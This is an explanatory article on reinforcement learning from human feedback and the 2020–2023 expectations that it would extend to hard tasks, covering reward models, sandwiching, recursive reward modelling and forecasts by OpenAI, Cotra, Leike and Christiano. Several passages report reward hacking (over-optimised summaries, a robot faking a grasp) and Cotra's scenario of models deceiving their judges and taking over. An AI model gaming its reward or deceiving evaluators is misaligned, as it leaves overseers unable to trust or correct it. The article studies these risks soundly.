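# Expectations in 2020–2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback would extend to hard tasks

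## How training on human preferences works, and what makes a task hard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also called preference training, trains an AI system on people's opinions of its output. People look at pairs of outputs and mark the one they like better. A second network, the reward model, learns from those marks to score any output, and the system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of RLHF in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) described it in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the central method for fine-tuning large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

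Between 2020 and 2023, AI laboratories and researchers wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback could extend from summaries and chat to expert judgement and research if AI systems helped people judge the outputs. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on where the training signal comes from and what makes an output hard to judge.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system has just done. In a video game, the score serves as the reward. For most tasks people want done, nobody has defined such a number, and a person cannot grade thousands of hours of the system's practice.

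Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking people only to compare short clips. A person saw two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. Contractors needed three to five seconds per choice. A network learned from these choices to score behaviour, and the system trained on the network's scores instead of directly on the person's judgements. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), called the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for it by hand, which produced a clumsier flip.

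### The steps for a language model

The procedure has more stages with language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages used for InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

During pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Next, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its GPT-3 model to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

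Next, the model wrote between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a contractor ranked them. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, all from reading one prompt. OpenAI collected rankings for 33,000 prompts and used them to train the reward model, a language model altered to output a single number instead of text.

No person takes part in the last stage. The model answers prompts from another set of 31,000, the reward model gives each finished answer one score, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At this stage the model learns about quality only through the reward model, so it can also learn the reward model's mistakes.

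Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, because early comparisons may teach the network only part of what people want. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training in 2017, for example, one system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and produced rallies that went on indefinitely.

### The reward model's loss

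A loss is the quantity that training makes as small as it can. For one comparison, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, r(x, chosen) is the score of the answer that the rater preferred, and r(x, rejected) is the score of the other answer. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the loss in this form, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged it over all the pairs in a ranking.

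Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.3 and answer B a score of 1.3. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap with a gradient 2.7 times as large. A gap of 0 corresponds to a predicted chance of 50%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%.

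The prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would give the same result. A reward is therefore meaningful only relative to other rewards. The formula goes back to a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Christiano and colleagues compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points gives the chance that one player beats the other. (A reward gap of 1 is worth about 174 Elo points.) They also adjusted the formula to assume that one answer in ten was random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. This lowers the 73% in the example to 71%.

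### The training objective and its penalty

Once the reward model is ready, the language model trains to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here y is the model's answer to prompt x, and E[ ] is the average over prompts and answers. π is the model in training, and ρ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. KL(π ‖ ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from ρ. It is the average, over the answers π writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely π is to write each answer than ρ is. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this drift.

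Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. Suppose training has made a 48-token summary 22,000 times more likely, which amounts to making each token about 23% more likely. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. The change is worthwhile if it raises the reward by more than that. A summary whose reward is 0.5 higher than the old one's is predicted to be preferred 62% of the time.

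Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 method to pretrained language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and they used the penalty for several reasons. It stops the model from settling on one stock answer. It also kept the text coherent and on topic in some tasks where raters had been asked to judge only the style. The most relevant reason for hard tasks is that a reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it has seen people compare. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. Raters liked the summaries better after mild optimisation. Under heavy optimisation, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

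### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model. If a system is asked for 17 × 24, a one-line program can compare its final answer with 408 and return 1 or 0. A reward computed by an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. Other checks run code against a set of tests or pass a formal proof to a proof-checking program. The same reinforcement learning algorithms work with verifiable rewards and reward models, but the two kinds of reward fail differently. A reward model can become less accurate as training changes the system's answers, while the check on 17 × 24 remains just as accurate. A check can still be too narrow, since this one gives the full reward for an answer of 408 even if the working is nonsense.

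Suppose a man of 70 who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether to stop it before having a tooth out. One answer is to skip it for a few days. Another is to keep taking it, get his clotting checked and warn the dentist. A program can't score these answers by comparing them with a stored string, because a good answer could take many forms and depends on the patient. A person, or a reward model that has learned from people, has to judge them. An examiner could turn the case into a multiple-choice question with an answer key. The reward would then be verifiable, but it would be for picking the right letter, which is a different skill from advising the man.

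Before chatbots were trained this way, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorted tasks by the training signal available for them. Winning at Go has an algorithmic signal, and driving "well" has a human one. The paper classed designing a transit system as "beyond human" because no single person can take in enough of the problem to judge a proposal, and waiting years to see how it turns out would make learning too slow.

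### Three reasons why a task resists judgement

Many tasks have no agreed measure of success, and preference training was an answer to that problem. People can recognise a graceful backflip or a good summary without being able to write down what makes it so. They also disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they made the same choice about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. This sort of disagreement is mostly noise, which tens of thousands of comparisons can average out.

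A task may also take too long to judge, and summarizing a novel is the clearest case. Judging the summary takes no special training, but in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), paid readers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book before they could write or assess a summary of it. A single passage took about two and a half minutes to read, and comparing summaries of it took another minute and a half. The researchers estimated that the labour used for 100,000 judgements on passages would have covered at most 2,000 books.

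Finally, the rater may lack the expertise, as in the warfarin question. Reading both answers takes a minute, but more time will not help a rater who knows no medicine. Casper and colleagues cite a similar case from programming, where Perry and colleagues (2022) found that people missed security flaws that AI coding assistants had introduced. Such errors do not average out, because most lay raters will tend to favor a wrong answer that sounds confident, and adding more raters will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

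The obstacles can occur together. Wu and colleagues imagined a model that summarises a whole sub-field of science, where a judge would need a great deal of both time and expertise. The obstacles can also occur separately. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the word "fuzzy" for tasks where no simple program can score the quality of the result. If a hard task is one whose result an ordinary paid rater cannot judge reliably alone, because they lack the time or expertise, then a fuzzy task need not be hard. The backflip is fuzzy but easy to judge. A long formal proof is hard because an ordinary rater could not judge it, but it is not fuzzy because a proof checker can verify it quickly.

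The early successes of preference training were almost all on fuzzy, easy tasks. People could judge the robot clips in seconds. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts of at most 512 tokens, from forums that the general public can follow, and trained on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. The prompts for InstructGPT ranged much more widely, but contractors judged the answers unaided, so the recorded success covers only what they could see. Wu and colleagues addressed the time that judging takes by having the model summarise short sections first and letting people judge summaries of those summaries. Their project was therefore an early trial of using AI to help the judge.

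Stiennon and colleagues described their techniques as suited to tasks where "it is feasible for humans to evaluate the quality of model outputs", and named tasks where this is not feasible as a direction for future work. OpenAI had warned in 2017 that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks right. Its example was a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The raters had enough time and expertise but could not judge depth on the screen, and extra visual cues solved the problem. Casper and colleagues were less hopeful about difficult tasks in general. They classed people's inability to evaluate such tasks well as a fundamental limitation, meaning one that no method still recognisable as RLHF could fully overcome.

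### From June 2017 to September 2024

Christiano and colleagues published the robot and Atari experiments in June 2017. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 in September 2019, Stiennon and colleagues to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, and Wu and colleagues to whole books in September 2021. InstructGPT followed in early 2022 and ChatGPT that November. By 2023 developers had used preference training on GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) pointed out that the method's optimisation tools came from control theory, where success is clearly defined, and that developers were now applying them to language, where a good result is often only vaguely defined.

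On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers, with checkable answers as a source of reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described comparable training for its R1 model in January 2025. The release of o1-preview is a sensible cut-off date for judging what preference training could do. Until then, preference training was the main form of reinforcement learning for language models, so any gain from reinforcement learning most likely came from human judgement. Later models are trained with both kinds of reward, so it is no longer possible to tell from a good result on a hard task which kind produced it.

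The September 2024 cut-off does not divide the two periods perfectly. Lambert and colleagues complained in 2023 that developers had published very little about their reward models or how they trained them, and some models from before the cut-off may well have been trained on checkable answers without anyone outside the company knowing. If so, preference training by itself achieved somewhat less than the record up to that date suggests.

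## What laboratories and researchers expected between 2020 and 2023

The statement that preference training would extend to hard tasks can mean two things. The skill claim is that training on human judgements would make models good at such tasks. The intent claim is that this training would keep models doing what people intend on such tasks, even where nobody can easily check.

For the man on warfarin, the skill claim is that training a model on judgements of medical answers makes it better at working out whether he should stop the drug. The intent claim is that the model gives him its best answer rather than the one that raters without medical training happen to like. Either claim could be true without the other. A model might give honest advice that is no better than before, or it might become excellent at medicine and still give the answers that raters want to hear.

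Most of the people quoted below worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and they wrote mainly about that problem. Some made forecasts, some set research goals, and Cotra adopted her strongest statement only for the sake of argument.

### Summaries, health advice and books, 2020–2021

At the end of their 2020 paper on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues left tasks that people cannot easily judge to future work, and suggested training AI systems to help people judge them. Their only real forecast was that reward models would probably work better than imitation for tasks where a good demonstration takes great skill or a lot of time. They had not tested this because collecting an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations would have cost too much.

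In its announcement of the same work, OpenAI gave the example of a question-answering model whose answers would take a person a lot of research to check. Tools could help people judge the answers, and if the tools were also AI models, people could improve them with feedback in the same way. OpenAI wrote that this "could allow humans to accurately evaluate model outputs for increasingly complicated tasks". The announcement outlined much of the later argument, but only as a possibility.

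In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (March 2021), Cotra suggested that GPT-3 had learned enough about illness to give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But it might instead answer as a random internet user would, because it had learned to continue text. She asked how people who know less about illness than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

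Cotra asked about drawing out knowledge a model already has. Preference training could therefore improve a model's answers to hard medical questions without teaching it any medicine, and a higher test score alone would not show whether the model had learned something new or was making better use of what it already knew.

She thought that the method behind the Reddit summaries "could plausibly work for significantly harder tasks", especially if people split the tasks into parts, and she wanted someone to try this systematically. She proposed testing it with sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback. People who know much less then try to match the result without the experts' help. In one of her examples, people who cannot code would supervise a model that writes short functions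 as well as software engineers could. In another, people fluent in only one of two languages would supervise translation between them. She guessed that the non-experts would need AI models to explain technical terms and find relevant papers, and that dividing each problem among many people would help.

Cotra thought it "pretty likely" that a successful approach to alignment would use AI tools to go beyond raw human judgement. She acknowledged that the models of 2021 might be too weak for the more ambitious sandwiching projects. She was "very unsure" how to check a model that surpasses every expert, but she thought techniques that had worked in sandwiching tests would "stand a good chance of just continuing to work".

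Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, commented on a draft. Cotra summed up his view as "cautious relative optimism" compared with his view of most other alignment work. But he warned her that, in that last step, non-experts might succeed in a test only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, because training had optimised it only lightly, or because the test resembled the training. He thought researchers who reported a success should list the conditions it might depend on. He also said that about 19 in 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well.

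Yudkowsky also noted that sandwiching is partly a test of skill, since it asks people to train a model to do better than their own unaided judgement. A method could pass this test without making the model any easier to align. He would have preferred work on where GPT-3 stores its medical knowledge and how to make it use that knowledge. He did not predict in these remarks that sandwiching would fail, so a successful experiment would not refute him.

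Evan Hubinger, also at MIRI, had the more practical worry that a team trying to produce good medical advice would spend most of its time on details specific to medicine and learn little about how to elicit models' knowledge. He partly changed his mind when Cotra replied that simply calling for honest models would lead researchers to fix errors that people can already spot.

In September 2021 Wu and colleagues, whose model summarised books in stages, wrote that their main interest was "scaling human feedback to hard problems". Their method of dividing a book suits only summarisation, but they thought that "the general techniques could be applied to any task". However, they cautioned that splitting up a task "could be fundamentally limiting", because it assumes that people or models can complete the parts separately. An early detail in a mystery may matter only at the end, and signs of growing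 resentment may each seem too slight to include in a chapter summary. They left open which tasks can be split without losing such information.

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) said that a scalable solution to alignment "needs to work" on tasks whose outputs are difficult or slow for people to judge. This was a requirement and did not predict that the solution would meet it. In *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, one participant expected OpenAI's method to produce worse summaries than training a model end to end on whole books. Without better ways of splitting tasks, developers who trained models on tasks people cannot oversee directly would have to rely on proxies, measures that are easy to obtain but only stand in for what people want.

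In December 2021, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded that year, published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. In the paper, Askell and colleagues wrote that it should be possible to work towards a general assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless, a research goal that does not single out hard tasks. They also found that models trained to rank answers by quality did better than models trained to imitate good ones, and often gained more from being larger. This result bears on the forecast that Stiennon and colleagues had made.

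### An assumption and a plan, 2022

Cotra assumed the strongest version of the skill claim in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (July 2022). She described a simple way to build an AI system that could transform science. A developer trains one large model on many challenging tasks at once, such as programming, forecasting and writing novels, using reinforcement learning on "human feedback and other metrics of performance". She called this human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT). Her "HFDT scales far" assumption is that training larger models on harder tasks, with the same basic strategy, eventually produces models that can advance frontier research on their own.

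Cotra found the assumption plausible enough to examine but wrote that she would not defend it. She said HFDT "may not work at all" and called the scenario "not my mainline picture". She expected slower progress, with more division of labour between models. She reported that others were more confident, including "increasingly many executives and ML researchers" at AI companies who thought something of this kind could work soon.

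HFDT is also broader than preference training. The hypothetical model in Cotra's essay might solve Olympiad mathematics problems, play chess, write software, answer questions and advise on business decisions. Its rewards can come from people, a game engine or other models, and its developers may rely entirely on an automatic score where they have a good one. For software, the reward can depend on how fast the code runs and on bugs that a compiler finds. A model that learned to do research mainly from checkable answers would therefore come close to her description of HFDT, but it would provide little evidence of what human judgements can teach.

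Cotra disagreed with the optimists about whether human feedback would make models try to do what people intend. She argued that people make systematic mistakes when they judge a model's work, so deceptive behaviour sometimes earns more reward than honest behaviour. A model skilled enough to do research would understand this and exploit it. In her scenario, training does produce such a model, and its skill is part of the reason it doesn't do what people intend. She concluded that an AI takeover was more likely than not if human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) scaled far and companies raced ahead with only basic precautions. Her scenario excluded advanced methods of helping people judge a model's work, which might keep pace with the model, but she noted that nobody yet had strong evidence that these were feasible.

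*Our approach to alignment research*, by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu (August 2022), set out OpenAI's plan to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge, and finally train models to do alignment research. OpenAI was counting on the assisted judging. "We don't expect RL from human feedback to be sufficient to align AGI", it wrote, referring to artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Preference training assumes that people can judge the work accurately, but OpenAI expected models to come to do work that people cannot judge well, and thought they might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear.

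The main remedy was recursive reward modelling, a plan that Leike and colleagues had published in 2018, when he was at DeepMind. People first train a model on a task they can judge, such as pointing out errors in a summary. That model helps them judge a harder task, and their feedback trains a second model to do that task. The second model can then help them judge an even harder one.

OpenAI's central forecast was that "without fundamentally new alignment ideas" it could "likely" build systems aligned well enough to advance alignment research substantially. It gave no date and did not know when its models would be capable enough to contribute. The forecast depended on the belief that judging alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI help.

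OpenAI wrote much less about how a model would become good at research. It described language models as "preloaded" with knowledge from the internet, and expected to build on future versions of its existing models. Under this plan, preference training mostly directs a skill that the model gets elsewhere. OpenAI also wrote that the plan might fail because assistants could amplify small biases in people's judgement, or because the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it wasn't aligned first.

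In November 2022, Anthropic's *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* reported a sandwiching experiment in which people who could chat with an unreliable model did better on two sets of questions than the model alone or the people alone. Anthropic called the results an "encouraging sign" that scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, would be "tractable to study with present models". That is a forecast about whether researchers could run useful experiments, not about how the experiments would turn out.

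### Leike's case for optimism, December 2022

The fullest defence of the approach is Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike aimed for a "minimal viable product", which he had proposed earlier that year, rather than a permanent solution to alignment. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to help people make faster progress on alignment. It would not need goals of its own, permanent memory or internet access, and it could be worse than people at most things. People would have to mistrust its work and discard whatever they could not rigorously check.

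Leike thought this was feasible mainly because he believed evaluation is easier than generation. If so, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over an equally capable AI system when checking its work, and can keep producing a training signal as tasks get harder. He conceded that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely" but argued that it only had to scale far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research.

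He then combined the two claims, forecasting that with a set-up like this, AI systems could do "pretty hard tasks while we can still recursively evaluate everything". Of all the statements from these years, this comes closest to a direct prediction that the method would extend to hard tasks in both senses. He gave no date and did not define "pretty hard".

Leike attributed most of the skill to language models in general, which had become much smarter over the previous five years. He expected that "at some point" they would outdo people at any part of his team's work that a model can do by reading and writing a limited amount of text. In his account, preference training drew out usefulness that the models already had, and InstructGPT had shown that a moderate amount of human feedback could draw out a great deal of it.

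Leike's optimistic essay contains hedges that are easy to overlook. He gave examples from games, consumer products and academic reviewing in which judging is easier than doing, then wrote that they do "not imply" the same for alignment research, although he thought they strongly suggested it. He warned that a malicious system could hide flaws that are much harder to find than ordinary mistakes. He also compared aligning current models to playing a game on easy mode, which researchers might win and still lose on hard mode.

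Leike suggested that success might look like an automated researcher writing papers on embedded agency that specialists regard as real progress, or finding something new and useful about how language models work inside. Embedded agency is the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. One reader accepted that the methods could help but objected that alignment would still lag behind the growth of AI abilities, so people would eventually have a system too powerful to control.

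Leike, like OpenAI's August plan, expected preference training without assistance to start failing once tasks became too hard for people to judge reliably. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he described a chart in which AI progress brings increasingly hard tasks within reach, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably judge stays the same.

### Christiano and the announcements of 2023

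Paul Christiano led OpenAI's work on preference training for language models until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he wrote that he had always seen the method as a first step. He argued that researchers could not study its deeper problems, or build anything more elaborate, until somebody had made the simple version work.

He expected simple versions to run into difficulties and thought they might be "totally unworkable". Judging the consequences of an action is hard, and a model might behave well until it had a chance to cause serious harm. He found it "very unclear" whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society. He considered debate and recursive reward modelling "plausible approaches to alignment for mildly superhuman systems". He was a little more confident about the wider programme, and wrote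 that solving the tractable problems gives "a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI".

Christiano was among those who doubted that preference training added much to models' skill. Critics had said that it sped up the development of dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable. He replied that it was not very important commercially at that time, because "Imitation learning works nearly as well", but he expected its importance to grow.

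The commenter Oliver Habryka found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which he attributed mostly to preference training. Christiano answered that side-by-side comparisons of two OpenAI models, one tuned by supervised learning and its successor by preference training, suggested a real but modest difference. He thought ChatGPT had spread because anyone could use it and it was built for conversation, and that supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

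If Christiano was right, the most famous product of preference training is weak evidence for the skill claim. But his remark was about how models were used in 2023, mostly on tasks for which a contractor could write a decent answer for the model to imitate. It does not settle what happens on tasks where good demonstrations are scarce, which is where Stiennon and colleagues, including Christiano, had expected human comparisons to have the advantage.

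DeepMind researchers held similar hopes. They had proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, and the company also hired Geoffrey Irving from OpenAI. Christiano recalled that Irving had joined OpenAI in 2017 to start with preference training and go beyond it with debate. Cotra also credited people at both OpenAI and DeepMind with thinking along the same lines as her 2021 proposal.

In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic described a range of possible worlds, from the most optimistic, in which existing techniques such as preference training are already largely sufficient for alignment, to the most pessimistic, in which alignment has no solution. Anthropic did not claim to know which was real, so the document is not a prediction that preference training would be enough.

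Only OpenAI set a deadline. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It stated that preference training would not scale to systems much smarter than people, and proposed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher first. OpenAI called the goal ambitious and acknowledged that it might fail, so July 2027 was a research target rather than a prediction of when the problems would be solved.

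Casper and colleagues published their survey of the limits of preference training in the same month. They agreed with OpenAI that people cannot judge hard tasks well enough. OpenAI hoped to improve their judgment with AI help, while Casper and colleagues recommended that developers treat preference training as one of several layers of protection and submit to auditing and disclosure standards. Evidence that unaided raters make mistakes on hard tasks supports both positions equally.

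### What would count for or against each statement

Few of these writers said what would prove them wrong. The tests below are ones that fit their wording.

| Statement | Kind and strength | Observation that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020: reward models cope better than imitation where demonstrations are costly | Forecast ("we believe", "more likely") | On expert tasks, comparisons train a better model than demonstrations that took the same effort |
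| OpenAI, 2020: AI tools let people judge increasingly complicated tasks | Possibility ("could") | Raters with AI help agree with careful experts on outputs that they misjudge alone |
| Cotra, 2021: the summarisation method works on significantly harder tasks | Possibility ("could plausibly") | Non-experts with help train a model as good as one that experts trained |
| Wu and colleagues, 2021: the techniques apply to any task | Possibility ("could") | Splitting works on tasks other than summaries without losing what matters |
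| Cotra, 2022: HFDT scales far | Assumption, undefended | A model trained this way does frontier research alone; if none does, the assumption fails but she has made no false forecast |
| OpenAI, 2022: current ideas suffice for AI that substantially advances alignment research | Forecast ("likely"), undated | Researchers adopt important results from such a system and can vouch for them |
| Leike, 2022: AI does "pretty hard tasks" and people can still evaluate everything | Forecast ("I expect"), undated | Developers reach hard tasks through assisted judging, without relying on work that nobody can check |
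| Christiano, 2023: imitation works nearly as well | Assessment of the time | Models trained by each method from the same base perform about equally |
| OpenAI, July 2023: core problems of superintelligence alignment solved in four years | Goal | A solution that outside specialists accept by July 2027 |

The forecasts without dates could still come true later, so they cannot clearly fail by any given year. Scoring them at a fixed date only shows how much of each has happened so far. The score also depends on how the reader interprets the vague adjectives. A generous reader could count a modest coding assistant as a system that advances alignment research, while a strict one would wait for a new idea that changes the field.

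### The argument underneath, in four premises

The optimists shared an argument that can be written as four premises. This is a reconstruction, and it follows Leike's essay most closely.

1. Fuzzy goals can be trained. A model can learn to do well at something that people recognise but no program can score.
2. Judging is easier than doing. A person can tell good work from bad on some tasks that they could not do themselves.
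3. AI help extends judging. With assistance, people can accurately judge work that would defeat them alone.
4. Training on such judgements raises skill at hard tasks.

Preference training cannot start without the premise about fuzzy goals. Leike considered the Reddit summaries the first convincing proof of that premise for language models. The premise does not address how difficult a task is.

If judging is easier than doing, people can supervise a model that is somewhat better than they are, but only up to a point. Someone may be able to follow a proof they could never have found, but there are longer proofs they could not follow.

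AI help is supposed to move that limit. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-line program and the rater cannot find the fault in it. An assistant reports that line 212 divides by zero whenever a list is empty. The rater now has to check only that line, and can reward the assistant if the report is correct. Leike applied the same idea to the assistants in another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An assistant makes it easier for a person to judge the original task, and because the assistant's own task is easier than the original one, its work is easier to judge too. This approach fails if a fault cannot be traced to a single line. Wu and colleagues had the same fear about novels, where a theme can depend on hundreds of small details.

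Of their premises, the optimists defended the one about skill the least. Even a perfectly accurate judge can teach a model very little. If the model never writes a sound research plan, the judge can only choose between unsound ones, and training will favour the less bad. The time needed for judging is another obstacle. If an assisted judgement of a research report took three hours, matching InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would take 99,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

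The skill claim depends on all four premises. The intent claim does not require the premise about skill, because the ability might come from pretraining, but it does require that a model trained on accurate judgements continue to behave well when nobody is judging. Leike did not want to assume this, and proposed that people keep checking some of a system's work for as long as it is in use.

Someone could therefore believe that AI help makes people better judges but doubt that their judgements would teach a model to do research. Christiano's view of the products of 2023 leaned that way. Cotra's 2022 scenario is nearly the opposite, with models that become brilliant researchers even though they can fool their human judges. Her models also learn from automatic scores, so even brilliant research by one of them would not show that human judgement had taught it.

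## Tasks that raters could judge unaided: summaries, instructions and sourced answers

Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind tested whether models could be trained to pursue fuzzy goals, using tasks such as short summaries, everyday instructions and factual answers with sources. The results largely support the idea, though mostly for work that an ordinary contractor could judge.

### Comparisons against a formula

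A program can roughly score a summary, usually with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much of its wording the summary shares with one a person wrote. Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with their raters' judgments. It matched the rater's preference about 57% of the time when both candidates came from a model trained only to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. For pairs from a model trained on comparisons, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward model still agreed with raters 62% of the time. Selecting summaries by ROUGE score also stopped improving them sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than selecting them with the reward model.

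The reward model had learned from 64,832 comparisons, and OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the project. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times larger. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, the figure was about 70%. Raters gave that model's summaries full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, against 23% for the users' summaries. Summaries that people quickly write for their own posts are not a high standard, and OpenAI thought its models had probably not reached human level.

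Some of the gain came from length, because raters tended to like longer summaries and the models learned to write about as much as the limit allowed. Adjusting for length cut the larger model's score from 70% to 65%, and length explained about a third of its lead over an imitation-trained model of the same size. The reward model also gave length more weight than people did. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version about three times in four, but the reward model scored it higher only about two times in three.

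The raters needed patience and some knowledge of ordinary life, and a specialist would have had no advantage. About two-thirds of the posts concerned relationships. In one, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 dreaded shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Of two summaries of her post, the first got a detail wrong, and the second was accurate but missed most of the story. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second. On comparisons that researchers also judged, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

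This took some effort. Contractors wrote down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post, discussed difficult cases in a shared chat room, and lost the job if their judgements were poor. Even so, the comparisons may have become harder as the model improved. Raters agreed with one another 71% of the time on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, but only 60% on pairs from its comparison-trained counterpart. The gap is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but two good summaries are probably harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones.

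Too much optimisation against the reward model ruined the summaries. When a 28-year-old man asked whether he was too old to take up gymnastics, the over-optimised model described him as a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by a string of question marks, some swearing and a plea for help. It used almost the same wording for a landlord who had not repaired a fridge. The reward model scored this text highly, but any rater could see that it was bad, so researchers could catch the failure by asking people to check. On a hard task, text that exploits the reward model might look good to raters too.

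*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports a close reproduction of the main result outside OpenAI. It used the same Reddit task and Pythia, a family of openly available language models.

### Following instructions

With InstructGPT, OpenAI extended the method to the wide range of prompts its customers wrote. About 46% of the prompts asked the model to write something, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Only 4% asked for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger.

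GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions. When the researchers added examples to GPT-3's prompt, the larger InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. Training on demonstrations improved GPT-3 more than prompting did, and training on comparisons improved it again. Raters who had supplied none of the training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so the model had learned more than the individual preferences of 40 contractors.

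Often the rater only had to notice whether the model had followed the instruction. When GPT-3 was asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced more story requests. When it was asked what a list in a short program was for, it offered four multiple-choice options. InstructGPT wrote the story and explained the list. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the difference and noted that the explanation of the list wasn't quite correct. Someone who cannot program could see that only InstructGPT had answered the question about the list, but would probably miss the mistake.

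The contractors rarely faced that difficulty, because the researchers generally told them to skip any comparison that required expertise they lacked. Many of the hard tasks that customers submitted would therefore have dropped out of the training data. InstructGPT's factual record is clearest on tasks where the rater had the evidence available. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should add nothing to the source, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

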